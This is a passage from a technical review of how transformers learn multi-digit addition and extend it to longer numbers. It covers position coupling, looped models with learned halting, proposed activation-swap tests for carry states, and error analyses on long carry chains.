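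One-layer models with four heads, trained on sums of up to 30 digits, scored above 95% exact match on 200-digit sums, the longest tested. Models trained on up to 10 digits stayed above 95% up to 70 digits, and models trained on up to 20 digits did so up to 135. These scores are medians over eight runs. Cho and colleagues picked the best version of each model by its loss on 200-digit sums, so long sums influenced which models they reported, though they weren't used in training.

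Two comparisons suggest that the main obstacle position coupling removed was aligning the digits. Models trained on the same random range of position numbers, but with a different number for every token, did not extrapolate well, so familiarity with the positions was not enough. In Cho and colleagues' own implementation, models with index hints could add numbers of up to about 50 digits but failed completely from 70 digits. Position coupling may work better because it merges a digit and its place value into one vector, whereas index hints are separate tokens that the model must connect to the digits and also write in its answer.

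The 200-digit scores give only a weak lower bound on how far the models can carry. A rule that could carry through at most two consecutive columns summing to nine would fail on more than 8% of random 200-digit sums, so a score above 95% rules it out. The scores don't rule out a rule that could carry through three, because it would fail on fewer than 1%.

The order of the answer digits still mattered after coupling solved the alignment problem. One-layer models that generated digits in forward order extrapolated less well and made some errors even at trained lengths. Limited lookahead would produce this pattern. A model that could carry across only one nine, like the one-layer model of Quirke and Barez, would fail on about 12% of random 30-digit sums and nearly 60% of 200-digit sums, even with perfect alignment. Sorting the forward-order models' errors by carry-chain length would show whether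 limited lookahead was the cause.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, independently developed almost the same method and called it Abacus embeddings. The method numbers each digit by its distance from the start of its own number. It uses no padding zeros and writes both operands and the answer in reverse, so the count begins at the units digit. Standard 16-layer models trained on up to 20 digits averaged 92.9% exact match on longer sums of up to 100 digits. Feeding a copy of the input into every layer roughly halved the errors.

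McLeish and colleagues hypothesized that finding a digit's place value is harder for a transformer than the addition itself. The improvement from the embeddings supports this. The embeddings also helped with a bitwise OR task, which requires matching up places but involves no carries. However, these results measure accuracy and do not identify how the models carry. Evidence from one-layer models cannot identify this either, because a 16-layer model could resolve carries in ways that are impossible with one layer.

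### A hand-built adder with one layer

Cho and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can add long numbers if it has coupled positions. They set all its weights by hand, and the model uses the previous-column shortcut.

The network represents each position number by a code of P values, each +1 or −1, which is enough for 2^P different positions. After the network writes an answer digit, one head uses these codes to find the two operand digits in the next column. The other head finds the operand digits a and b and the answer digit c in the column just finished. The feed-forward layer requires sums as input, but attention produces averages. Both heads therefore also attend to a start token with the value 0, and the network multiplies the first head's average by 3 and the second's by 4 to recover the sums.

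To test for a carry, the network computes a + b − c. School addition gives c = a + b + (carry in) − 10 × (carry out), so

a + b − c = 10 × (carry out) − (carry in).

The result is 10 or 9 if the finished column sent a carry on, and 0 or −1 if it did not. The feed-forward layer divides this number by 10, adds it to the sum of the next column's digits, and adds 0.21 as a safety margin against small errors in attention. The last digit before the decimal point is the answer digit. For 381 + 619, the steps are:

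| Digit to write | Sum of that column's digits | a + b − c in the finished column | Total | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 10 | 0 (no finished column) | 10.21 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | 10.21 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10.11 | 0 |
| Leading digit | 0 | 9 | 1.11 | 1 |

The carry from the units passes through two nines in this sum. It would pass through two hundred nines by the same steps, because the carry computation doesn't depend on the length of the sum or the chain of nines.

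The network does have a maximum length. If d is the embedding size, meaning how many values the network stores for each token, it can add numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, for d of at least 21. The brackets mean rounding down. Seventeen of the values hold digits and intermediate results, and the rest hold position codes. An embedding size of 33 is enough for 254 digits. At 512, the size of most of the trained one-layer models, the limit is about 2 × 10^74 digits. This limit comes entirely from alignment, since longer numbers need more position codes but no extra machinery for carrying.

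Longer sums also require sharper attention. In the proof, a matching token's attention score exceeds every other token's by at least ln N + 6, where N is the number of tokens in the sum. This minimum margin is 9.5 for a 10-digit sum and 12.4 for a 200-digit sum. A fixed set of weights can therefore handle sums up to any length that the position codes allow, but not longer ones.

This requirement may explain why the trained models reached further after training on longer sums. If training widens the score gap only until attention is sharp enough for the longest training sums, attention should become too diluted at a fixed multiple of that length. The models trained on up to 10 and 20 digits reached 70 and 135 digits, each about seven times the trained length. Two data points are not much evidence, but sharpening the trained models' attention would test the explanation.

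### Do trained models match the hand-built one?

To test whether training finds the kind of weights proved to exist, Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer model with two heads on sums of up to five digits, then averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit sums. The attention patterns closely resembled those in the construction. One head attended mainly to the two operand digits in the next column, and the other to the three digits in the column just finished. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model learned separate components for adding digits and predicting carries.

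Attention maps are usually weak evidence, because information in a deep transformer can reach the output by many routes. In a one-layer transformer, a prediction can use only the current token and what the heads bring in from earlier tokens. If neither head brings in anything from lower columns, the model can detect a carry only from the column it has just finished, so the length of the carry chain cannot affect its prediction. The second head's attention to the answer digit also fits the shortcut, since a model that recomputed the carry from the operands would not need that digit.

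The published maps do not quite establish this, because they omit attention weights below 1%, and weights that small could still convey carries. A carry enters a column exactly when the lower digits of the two numbers, read as decimal fractions, add up to 1 or more. A head could estimate that total by giving each lower column a tenth of the weight of the one above it. This would work for short carry chains but fail on long ones, because the head's precision is limited. After the first two or three columns, the weights would be too small to appear on the maps.

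The maps also come from a model tested only one digit beyond its training range, not from the models that added 200-digit numbers. They support alignment more directly than carrying, because attention finds the right tokens. The account of how the feed-forward layer uses the three digits from the finished column is inferred from the construction, and Cho and colleagues did not test it by ablation or activation patching.

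Planting a false answer digit would test it and could show which version of the shortcut a model had learned. The hand-built network would carry whenever the column sum exceeds the planted digit by 6 or more. If the column sums to 9, it should carry with a planted 3 but not with a planted 5. A model that checks whether the answer digit is smaller than the column sum would carry in both cases, and the reversed-addition program of Zhou and colleagues would carry in neither.

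### Adding more than two numbers

*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to sums of many numbers. The model writes a running total after each operand, so each step adds only two numbers. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, each with its digits reversed. Each token has two position numbers, one for its column and one that matches each operand to its running total.

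The models trained on problems with two to ten operands of up to 10 digits each. The test problems had up to 30 operands of up to 30 digits each, and the largest require 1,023 correct tokens in a row. Small models with two layers and two heads per layer had a median exact-match accuracy of at least 90% across the entire range. For larger models with six layers and eight heads per layer, the lowest median was 67.8%.

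Long series of additions reveal a short lookahead better than single sums do. A rule that carried across at most two nines would make a mistake in about 30% of the largest problems, so the small models must be able to carry further. But a rule that carried across at most three would fail on only 3% or 4%, so these scores don't rule it out.

The smallest models, with one layer and two heads, could add more operands than in training but failed as soon as the operands were longer. Adding more operands only requires the model to repeat an addition of familiar length. This shows that a model can reuse its addition procedure many times without being able to extend it to new columns.

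This work also includes a hand-built transformer, with one layer and four heads, that solves the whole task. Its embedding size needs to grow only with the logarithms of the number of operands and their length. The running totals make this possible because they let the model find the units digit of the answer from just the units digits of the next operand and the latest total, instead of reading one digit from every operand.

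Cho and colleagues also examined a trained model of the same size on sums of eleven 11-digit numbers, one more operand and one more digit than in training. At most steps, each head attended to only a small, fixed number of tokens, typically one among the operands and one among the running totals. A six-layer model without running totals or coupled positions attended to all eleven operands at once. These attention maps are good evidence that the running totals keep the number of relevant tokens constant. Like the earlier maps, they show which digits the model attends to but not how it computes a carry.

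### Learning from longer versions of related tasks

A model can also extend its range without coupled positions if it is trained on related tasks with longer numbers. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers with rotary position codes on reversed addition of up to 16 digits. Models trained only on addition failed beyond 16 digits. They then added two tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits. In the no-carry task, the model writes only the last digit of each column's sum. In the carry-only task, it writes a 1 for each column that receives a carry and a 0 for every other column. After training on all three tasks, the best models could add numbers of up to about 32 digits.

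The answers to the two extra tasks are enough to work out the full sum. For 381 + 619, written here in the usual order, the no-carry answer is 0990 and the carry-only answer is 1110. Adding these column by column, and keeping only the last digit of each result, gives 1000. The model had therefore already practised finding carries in 32-digit sums as a separate task. Its success shows that it can combine skills from different tasks, but does not show that a carry rule learned on 16-digit numbers extends to 32 digits.

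Accuracy remained low on sums of more than 32 digits, which were longer than anything in the joint training. Between 17 and 32 digits, accuracy varied widely across five random starting points and fluctuated during training. In experiments with other lengths, transfer was strongest when the maximum lengths of the main and extra tasks differed by no more than a factor of two.

Alignment probably explains much of the benefit. Cai and colleagues reverse both the operands and the answer, so when the operands are equally long, each length again has its own fixed distances to the matching digits. The extra tasks use the same layout, so they train the model on exactly the distances it needs for sums of 17 to 32 digits, but not on those it needs for longer sums.

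When Cai and colleagues used only one of the two tasks, no-carry practice helped more than carry-only practice. If the main benefit were a better carry rule, we would sooner expect the opposite. However, the comparison is confounded, because carry-only answers contain only 0s and 1s and so give no practice in writing sums. The carry-only task also needs a different carry rule from addition, because its output already contains the previous carry, while in addition the model has to infer that carry from an answer digit.

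Training on longer subtraction problems as an extra task helped the model add longer numbers. Training it to copy the first operand of long addition problems did not, so exposure to long inputs was not enough by itself. Copying requires the model to find the digits of one operand, but not to match them with the digits of the other, as subtraction does.

Cai and colleagues also investigated whether addition and the extra tasks used the same attention heads. They ablated each of the 36 heads in turn to map the heads important to each task, and they compared the tasks' attention patterns directly. They repeated both measurements at different stages of training and compared them with the gap between the two tasks' accuracy curves. For related arithmetic tasks, the maps and the attention patterns became more alike as this gap narrowed, but they found no such relationship for addition and copying.

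The ablations are causal evidence that particular heads matter for a task. But the link between shared heads and better extrapolation is only a correlation across stages of training, and a third factor could produce it. For example, if the experimenters ablated heads on sums that the model already got wrong, accuracy would have little room to fall. The map of important heads for addition would then differ from the other task's map simply because the model was failing at addition.

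The maps also do not show whether a shared head aligns digits or carries. Addition and subtraction both require the model to match digits and to pass a carry or borrow between columns, so the head could be doing either. Activation patching could distinguish the two. An experimenter could take two 24-digit carry-only problems that differ only in whether one column receives a carry, and copy a shared head's output from each into the same 24-digit addition. If the addition's answer digit in that column differed by exactly one between the two patched runs, the head would convey the carry in both tasks. If the head only aligned digits, the answer digit would be the same in both runs.

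## Looped transformers that add longer numbers

Unlike a standard transformer, whose stack of layers is fixed, a looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly, with the same weights each time, and can repeat it more often for longer inputs. If x(t) holds the model's internal states at all tokens after t repetitions and F is the shared block, the update is

x(t+1) = F(x(t)).

Some versions also add the embedded input e at every repetition, giving x(t+1) = F(x(t) + e), so that the original digits stay available.

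Looping suits school addition, which repeats one step for every column. A fixed stack of layers that moved a carry up one column per layer would have to learn the step separately in each layer, and it would run out of layers on a long enough carry chain. A looped model needs to learn the step only once. But sharing weights does not force a model to learn such a step. The block could behave differently at each repetition and work only for the numbers of repetitions used in training.

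### An addition program built from one repeated step

RASP-L, the language of short transformer programs, has no loops, so *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) defines a wider class of programs called n-RASP-L. Such a program repeats one RASP-L program T(n) times, where n is the length of the problem, and may include a preparation step before the loop and a finishing step after it. Only the number of repetitions changes with length.

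Their program for adding two n-digit binary numbers uses n + 1 repetitions. It first lines up the operands in two rows. Each repetition then computes a row of column sums without carries, with a 1 wherever exactly one of the old rows had a 1, and a row of new carries, with a 1 wherever both did. The carries belong one column further left, but information in this kind of transformer can only move right. The program therefore leaves the carries in place and shifts the column sums one place right, which has the same effect.

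For 001 + 111 = 1000, or 1 + 7 = 8, the rows look like this when written by place value:

| Repetitions done | Partial sum | Carries still to add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0001 | 0111 |
| 1 | 0110 | 0010 |
| 2 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 3 | 0000 | 1000 |
| 4 | 1000 | 0000 |

The two rows add up to 8 at every stage, because a + b = (a XOR b) + 2 × (a AND b) for any two binary numbers. Each repetition clears at least one more column of the carry row, starting from the right. The total fits into n + 1 columns, so no carries remain after n + 1 repetitions. This proves the program is correct at every length, but a model trained on addition may learn a different method.

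After n + 1 shifts, the partial sum has also moved from the second operand's columns to the places where the model must write the answer. The program thus avoids the position arithmetic that ruled out a simple RASP-L program for plain addition.

### Training with a known number of steps

Fan and colleagues trained a looped model with a three-layer block and no position codes on random binary sums of 1 to 19 digits, with operands of equal length and answers in forward order. The model produced all the answer digits together after its last loop, so it could not infer a carry from a digit it had already written. For an n-digit sum, the researchers ran the block n times and trained only on the final answer. Because the model had to finish 12-digit sums after 12 loops and 13-digit sums after 13, they expected the block to learn a reusable step.

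The looped models were still almost perfect by exact match on random sums ten digits longer than the longest in training. Standard models with 20 times as many layers as the looped block failed at that length. Models that looped a fixed 20 times and wrote one token at a time did better than the standard models but worse than those with a variable number of loops.

The model is given the number of steps during training, so it does not have to learn that longer sums need more steps, or how many more. In the main tests, the experimenters also set the number of loops from the true length of the sum. The model did almost as well on addition when they instead chose the loop at which it was most confident in its answer, so it does not depend on being given the number of steps during testing.

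The clock does not determine what happens in each loop, and the trained model does not seem to run the printed program. The program needs n + 1 repetitions, but the model had only n loops. An extra repetition of the program would also move the answer one place too far right, but the trained model's answer stayed correct for some loops after it was complete. The model may do more than one carrying step per loop, or use many of its loops to move digits into place.

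Tests on random sums do not rule out the second possibility, because long carries are rare in them. In binary, a column passes on a carry when its two bits differ, which happens half the time, but the repeated-pass method still needs only about log₂ n passes on average, or about five for 30 digits. Using the lookahead formula from the first section, with a 1/4 chance of creating a carry and a 1/2 chance of passing it on, a rule that carried across at most eight columns that pass on a carry would fail on about 1% of random 30-digit sums. A rule that carried across at most 18, enough for every sum in training, would fail on about five in a million. Near-perfect accuracy therefore rules out a short lookahead but not one that reaches just as far as training required. A hard-carry test at 30 digits would distinguish that rule from a general one.

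### A model that learns when to stop

*Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition* (Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes a model that loops a single layer with two attention heads and has no position codes. It adds decimal numbers and writes the answer one digit at a time. Both operands and the answer are reversed, so 23 + 18 = 41 becomes 32+81=14. The model receives the input only before the first loop.

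The model uses a method called PonderNet to learn when to stop. At every loop, an extra output gives each token a probability of stopping there if it has not stopped already. The training loss averages the prediction errors at all loops, weighted by the probability of stopping at each, and adds a penalty that favours short computations. In testing, a token stops once its cumulative stopping probability reaches 20%.

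Three training ranges gave these results:

| Operand lengths in training | Longest length with over 99% exact match | Exact match at that length | Ratio to longest trained length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 digits | 13 digits | 100.0% | 1.3 |
| 1–20 digits | 34 digits | 99.7% | 1.7 |
| 1–40 digits | 72 digits | 99.5% | 1.8 |

Each row describes one trained model. The length is that of the longer operand, and the accuracy is an average over all lengths of the shorter one. At 34 digits, the average covers 67 combinations of lengths, only one of which has two 34-digit numbers. Judging by the average alone, accuracy on that combination could be as low as 80%.

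Ibrahimli and colleagues also divided the test sums into groups with no carry, short carries and long carries. Accuracy on the long-carry group stayed close to that on the others until the numbers approached the length at which the model began to fail. If the model could look only a few digits ahead, accuracy would have fallen first on sums with long carries. The model's limit therefore seems to come from the length of the numbers rather than the length of the carry chains. If the sums are random, this comparison is less demanding than a hard-carry test, because a carry passes through four or more columns that sum to nine in only about one random 34-digit sum in 700.

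As a control, they trained a model on sums of up to 20 digits with a fixed 40 loops and no stopping mechanism. It learned sums of the training lengths but did much worse than the halting models on sums of 21 to 30 digits. They conclude that learned halting helps the model extrapolate.

This control was trained only once, while the halting results are averaged over three runs. It also differs from the halting model in two ways. It can't choose when to stop, and it learns only from its output after loop 40, while the halting model learns from its predictions at many different loops. The varied training signal might matter more than the ability to choose when to stop.

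Another experiment makes this plausible. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained looped models without learned halting to follow 32-step procedures. When training always used four more loops than the number of steps, accuracy fell to 30% if the model kept looping until loop 64. When training used between zero and eight extra loops, chosen at random with the same average of four, accuracy at loop 64 was 86%. The inputs were no longer than those in training, so this result is about extra loops, not longer inputs. A better control for addition would use a random number of training loops and no halting mechanism, over several runs.

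### Why later digits take more loops

The halting model uses more loops for later answer digits, and this trend continues beyond the trained lengths. Ibrahimli and colleagues examined its state just before it writes each digit. They found a diagonal boundary, which they call the computation frontier, when they plotted loops against digit positions. Digits near the units end become ready after a few loops, and higher digits become ready later, roughly along a straight line:

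τ(k) ≈ αk + β,

where τ(k) is the loop at which answer digit k becomes ready.

Four measures follow this line:

- A linear probe can read the digit's position in the answer at around the loop when the digit is ready.
- The model's own output layer begins to give the correct digit a high probability.
- The internal state changes most from one loop to the next.
- The probability of stopping rises shortly after the correct digit becomes readable.

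Ibrahimli and colleagues interpret the frontier as "algorithmic time", meaning that the loops apply a digit-by-digit addition rule in order. They call their evidence observational and say they would need interventions to establish whether the frontier is necessary.

The four measures are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The output layer computes its prediction from the internal state, so a sharp change in the prediction requires a change in that state. Training also rewards the model for stopping where its prediction is good, so in any model that has learned the task, the stopping probability should rise after the correct digit appears.

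The position probe is less closely tied to the output, but Ibrahimli and colleagues had to train a separate probe for each loop because a single probe trained on the states from all loops could not decode the position. The model therefore has no code for "seventh digit" that one linear probe can decode at every loop. It could still reuse the same step if it only marks the active column, since that requires no absolute column number.

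More importantly, the frontier may have little to do with carrying. Because the output is reversed, the model can infer each carry from the column it has just finished, and this takes no more work at the fiftieth digit than at the second. Finding the fiftieth digit of each operand could take more work, because the model has no position codes. If it moved along the operands by a fixed number of columns per loop, later digits would need more loops, even if the model read every carry from the written answer. Ibrahimli and colleagues partly support this explanation when they suggest that looping lets the model develop the digit coordinates that other methods supply.

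They describe training probes for the incoming carry at each loop, but they report no accuracy for them. Successful probes could have helped distinguish the two explanations, but would not have settled the question. The previous column's digits already determine the carry, so a probe might recover it whether or not the model passes it along internally.

A simple control is to train the same architecture on the no-carry task that Cai and colleagues used, in which the model writes only the last digit of each column sum. If later digits still need more loops, forming the same diagonal frontier, then finding the digits is enough to explain it. If they don't, carrying is the more likely explanation.

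The growing number of loops is also not proof that a model has learned a general procedure, because a model can use more loops on harder inputs without having a solution that works at every size. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, trained looped models to set the number of loops for each token. On 23 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and finding shortest paths, the models used more loops on larger inputs without being told which were harder. Yet accuracy dropped sharply at sizes the models hadn't trained on, even sizes between ones they had. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned solutions for particular sizes. None of the tasks was long addition, and the models could use at most six loops, so the result is weak evidence about whether looped models can extrapolate when they have enough loops.

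### What causal experiments on related tasks found

Experiments on other step-by-step tasks show that looped models can pass a running state forward and use it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues studied Mealy machines, which read a sequence of symbols, update a state after each one and produce an output. School addition is a Mealy machine with two states, carry and no carry, though those in the study had four, six or eight. Each prompt listed its machine's rules. The models trained on sequences of up to 32 symbols.

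In these models, the answer for position k first became correct at loop k. The experimenters paired inputs that differed only in their first eight symbols and copied one internal state, at position 8 and loop 8, from one run into the other. The second run should then continue as if its machine were in the first run's state. All 24 later states and outputs matched this prediction in all 237 usable pairs, in each of ten models. The copied state therefore contained what the later steps needed. The sequences were no longer than those in training, so this experiment does not test whether the mechanism works on longer ones.

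Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, did intervene on a model while it processed inputs longer than those it was trained on. They used Fan and colleagues' set-up for tasks that include modular arithmetic. In that task, each step multiplies a running value by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 11. Training inputs had at most 12 tokens. The model kept the running value at the position where it would write its answer, while its attention moved along the input by one token per loop.

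On 15-token inputs, removing the attention from the answer position to the current input token cut accuracy from 96.9% to 10.9%. Replacing the stored value with the one from the loop before or after also damaged the computation, though the model still attended to the right token. Both the moving attention and the stored value mattered beyond the training range. In a related task, following links between entities, the researchers copied the running state from one 20-token input to another. In 95.2% of cases, the model then applied the second input's next link to the first input's entity, at a step beyond any in training. The researchers did not run this swap for modular arithmetic.

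Liang and colleagues also found that a model can extrapolate without keeping track of every intermediate value. With remainders modulo 50, their model gave correct answers on longer inputs even though most early values were hard to read from its internal state. They suggest that this is possible because some steps turn different values into the same result. For example, multiplying either 1 or 6 by 10 leaves a remainder of 10 modulo 50, so later steps don't depend on which of the two it was.

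Addition erases differences even more often, because a column passes on its incoming carry only when its two digits sum to 9. In random decimal sums, the incoming carry therefore has no effect on higher columns in nine columns out of ten, so a model has little need to keep a running carry. It can't rely on this shortcut when many consecutive columns sum to 9.

Looped models also have limits that extra loops do not remove. In the link-following task, the model failed on all 64 of Liang and colleagues' 30-token examples, making its first error after about seven loops on average. That is well within the trained range, so the extra input must have disrupted the computation before the number of loops became unfamiliar. Copying in the running state from a matching 20-token input raised accuracy on steps 12 to 19 from 5.5% to 83.6%. This is consistent with a reusable procedure whose state degrades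 on longer inputs.

Too many loops can also cause errors. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified looped model that decides which points in a network are connected. After training with three loops on paths of four points, the model solved paths of 16 points with six loops, but failed with too few or too many loops. Ibrahimli and colleagues suggest that their adder may fail because it stops too early or because its internal state drifts. Running it for more loops on 40-digit sums could distinguish these causes, since extra loops should help only if it stopped too early.

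### A swap that would test for a carry state

None of these causal experiments used ordinary addition. A similar swap could show whether a looped adder passes a carry from column to column. Quirke and colleagues ran a related test on standard transformers. When they swapped internal states so that only the deciding carry changed, the affected answer digit changed and the others did not. Swaps between sums of the same class had no such effect.

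A looped adder could be given two sums that differ only in one low column, which contains 1 + 2 in one sum and 6 + 7 in the other. These add to 3 and 13, so the answer digit in that column is 3 both times and only the carry differs. In both sums, each of the next ten columns adds to 9, and the column above them adds to 5. Those eleven digits of the answer are a 5 followed by ten 9s without the carry, and a 6 followed by ten 0s with it. For Fan and colleagues' binary model, the low column could contain 0 + 0 or 1 + 1, and each column above it could contain a 0 and a 1.

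The experimenter takes the internal state for a column halfway up the run of 9s in the sum with the carry, copies it into the same column of the sum without the carry, and lets the remaining loops finish. If the model passes a carry state along, the 9s above that column should become 0s and the 5 should become a 6. The digits below that column and those above the 5 should stay the same.

If the model writes one digit at a time, as Ibrahimli and colleagues' does, the experimenter should supply the same answer digits in both runs. Otherwise the written answer would contain 9s in one run and 0s in the other, and copying a state could also copy information about a written digit. If the copied state still changes the next digit when the answer digits match, the model has an internal carry that it computed from the operands. If the state has no effect but replacing the last written 9 with a 0 adds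 a carry, the model reads its carries from the written answer.

Several controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- **Same carry:** Copying a state between sums with different low digits but the same carry should change nothing.
- **Different upper digits:** Copying the state into a sum with other digits further up should combine the copied carry with the receiving sum's own digits. Otherwise the state may contain a finished answer. The column sum at the copied position should still match, as in the multiplication swaps of Satariyan and colleagues, which succeeded in 85–95% of cases with matching but only about 10% without it.
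- **Several loops:** The experimenter should repeat the swap at different loops. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that freezing a state as soon as its answer became readable ruined later steps, while waiting two to four loops longer did not. A swap at the wrong time could therefore fail even if the model uses a carry state.
- **Several positions together:** A carry may depend on more than one internal state. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that, in 171 of 185 runs on language models, a predicted interaction between two components was over ten times more visible when both were patched together. A failed swap at one position is thus weak evidence that no carry state exists.

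The experimenter should then compare the same swaps across lengths. For a model trained on up to 20 digits, this could mean using a run of ten nines in both 15-digit and 30-digit sums. Similar effects at both lengths would show that the model uses the same carry mechanism on longer numbers. Extending the run to 25 nines would test a carry chain longer than any in training. If the copied carry then changed only part of the run, the mechanism would have a limited range, even if the model added random numbers almost perfectly.

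## Errors on long carry chains in models trained from scratch

Swapping a model's internal states requires access to them. Wrong answers are easier to collect and can be nearly as informative if the test sums isolate the carry chain. The ideal test keeps the numbers at one length, varies how many nines a carry has to cross, and records the first digit the model gets wrong. Most experiments close to this design use sums no longer than those in training.

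### Three faults and their error patterns

Suppose every test sum has 30 digits and a carry has to cross m columns, each with digits that sum to 9. Once m exceeds the limit of a limited-lookahead rule, the rule gets every sum wrong if it omits the carries it cannot trace, and about half of them wrong if it sets those carries at random. A noisy carry step fails at each column with a small probability p, so accuracy declines smoothly as (1 − p)^m. If p is 1%, accuracy is 95% when m is 5 and 78% when m is 25. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) also assumes independent errors for one type of carry mistake in large language models. Misaligned digits lower accuracy equally for every m.

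The first error matters because one missed carry can make several digits wrong. In 347281 + 452753 = 800034, a forward model that fails to trace the carry starts its answer with 7. If it then infers the remaining carries from the digits it has written, it writes 9 in each of the next three columns and ends with 799934. A reversed model that loses the carry out of the tens column gives the same wrong answer, but its first mistake is the hundreds digit. The same answer can therefore come from failing to trace a carry across several columns or from missing it in a single step, and only the order in which the model writes the digits distinguishes the two.

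### Errors on random sums of up to 100 digits

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers to add numbers of 1 to 40 digits. They reversed the operands and the answer, added index hints, and used a position encoding called FIRE, which scales the distance between tokens by the length of the text so far. The best of ten runs scored over 98% exact match on 100-digit addition. Runs that differed only in their initial weights or the order of their training data were all perfect at trained lengths, but their accuracy at 100 digits ranged from near zero to near-perfect.

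They sorted the errors by whether a carry was involved, found the two groups almost equal in size, and concluded that carrying is not a major obstacle to length generalization. They must have counted errors in individual digits, not whole sums, because only about one random 100-digit sum in 10^26 has no carries. About half the columns in a random sum receive a carry, so equal numbers of errors mean roughly equal error rates with and without a carry.

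Dropped carries therefore cannot explain most of these errors, since they affect only digits that should have received a carry. The models could still be guessing when they cannot trace a carry, because guessing would add false carries about as often as it missed real ones. To test this, the researchers could have compared errors in digits one place to the left of a column that sums to 9 with errors in all other digits. Only one column in ten sums to 9, so if the models were losing track of carries across these columns, most errors would fall on a tenth of the digits.

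Errors on 100-digit sums were spread evenly across the columns when averaged over the ten runs, although some saved versions of the models made more errors at particular positions. Excluding two runs that got almost everything wrong, more than 90% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found no systematic error and suggest that the mistakes may come from the occasional attention failures that Liu and colleagues described. Models with other position encodings failed more systematically, failing to locate where the addition began or ended and stopping too early.

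The share of single-digit errors may also help identify the carry rule. Suppose a reversed model writes a random wrong digit and then infers the next carry from it. If it carries whenever the answer digit is smaller than the column sum, it will get the next carry wrong about 32% of the time on random sums. If it uses the test in the RASP-L program, which uses the answer digit only when the column sums to 9, it will get the next carry wrong about 6% of the time. A model that recomputes carries from the operands would not spread the error. A single-digit share above 90% fits the second and third rules but not the first.

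This inference assumes that each slip produces a random digit. If the slips are misread carries, the digit is off by one, and under both versions of the shortcut about 90% of slips should make only one digit wrong. The sizes of the errors would show which assumption is right, but the paper does not report them.

The analysis also does not cover long chains. The best model's score at 100 digits rules out a lookahead of two nines but not of three, because only about four of the 1,000 random sums at that length would contain a carry that crosses four or more nines.

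On 11-digit sums, models trained on up to 10 digits without index hints often picked digits next to the ones they should have added, so carrying was clearly not the main problem. Writing the matching operand digits side by side in the input did not help, because the models then made the same kind of error in the output positions.

FIRE models with forward output still extrapolated, but their accuracy declined beyond 60 digits. Zhou, Alon and colleagues suggest that carry propagation had exceeded the models' capacity, but they did not test this by sorting the errors by carry. A fixed lookahead would fail roughly in proportion to length, so 60-digit sums should already show more than half the failure rate of 100-digit sums. A decline that begins around 60 digits does not fit this well and looks more like a procedure that degrades with length.

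### Chains of up to 28 nines at a fixed length

*The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) comes closest to the ideal design. Kim and No trained small two-layer transformers on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers and tested them on sums of the same length. The test sums contain runs of consecutive columns in which each pair of digits adds to 9, with the minimum run length varying from 4 to 28 columns. Some runs receive a carry and others do not, so a model cannot succeed by always assuming a carry.

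These are masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens from the visible ones and can write the answer digits in any order. They usually fill in the digits predicted with the most confidence first. Kim and No also made the same models write the units digit first and work upwards, without supplying any correct digits.

They compared three ways of training. Standard training hides digits at random. PUMA trains on the partial answers that arise when the most confident digits come first. PAPL gives more weight to digits that the model already finds likely. The table shows exact match on 500 sums per row:

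| Shortest run of nines in the test sums | Standard, most confident first | Standard, units first | PUMA, most confident first | PUMA, units first | PAPL, most confident first | PAPL, units first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 100% | 86.8% | 100% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| 12 | 99.6% | 100% | 86.4% | 100% | 61.8% | 72.4% |
| 20 | 98.4% | 100% | 82.6% | 100% | 46.2% | 58.0% |
| 24 | 99.4% | 100% | 86.8% | 100% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
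| 28 | 99.2% | 100% | 90.8% | 100% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

All three models scored at least 99.9% on ordinary sums in either order. On long chains, PUMA's accuracy drops to about 87% at runs of four nines and then hardly changes, which is what a short lookahead would produce. In the long-chain sums that Kim and No examined, every failure of the standard and PUMA models was at the first column above the run of nines. The models wrote that column's digit as if a carry had come in when the column created a carry of its own, and as if none had come in when it stopped carries.

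In 751 cases, about a third of those examined, the PUMA model filled in this digit before any digit in the run, and it followed the same local rule every time. The digit was correct in the 441 cases where the rule happened to give the right carry and wrong in the other 310. Those errors amount to nearly 14% of all the cases examined, about the same as the model's average error rate on long-chain sums, so this rule explains almost all of its failures.

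Yet the same PUMA model made no errors when it wrote the units digit first, an order that lets it recover each carry from the column it has just finished. An error pattern can therefore show that a model did not trace a carry when writing in one order, but its weights may still contain a usable carry rule.

The units-first results also show extrapolation to longer carry chains, though not to longer numbers. If the training sums were random, 20,000 of them would contain about five runs of five or more nines and probably none of seven. Yet the standard and PUMA models solved all 500 sums with runs of at least 28.

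In units-first order, the PAPL model's accuracy falls by about 3% of its remaining value with each additional nine in chains of 4 to 20 nines, much as it would if each carry step occasionally failed. Accuracy then collapses on longer chains, so the model fits none of the simple patterns. The chain's length might cause the collapse, but a run of 28 nines in a 32-digit sum has to begin near the units end, so the test varies the chain's position as well as its length. Testing chains of the same length at different positions in longer numbers would separate the effects of length and position.

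### More carries than in training

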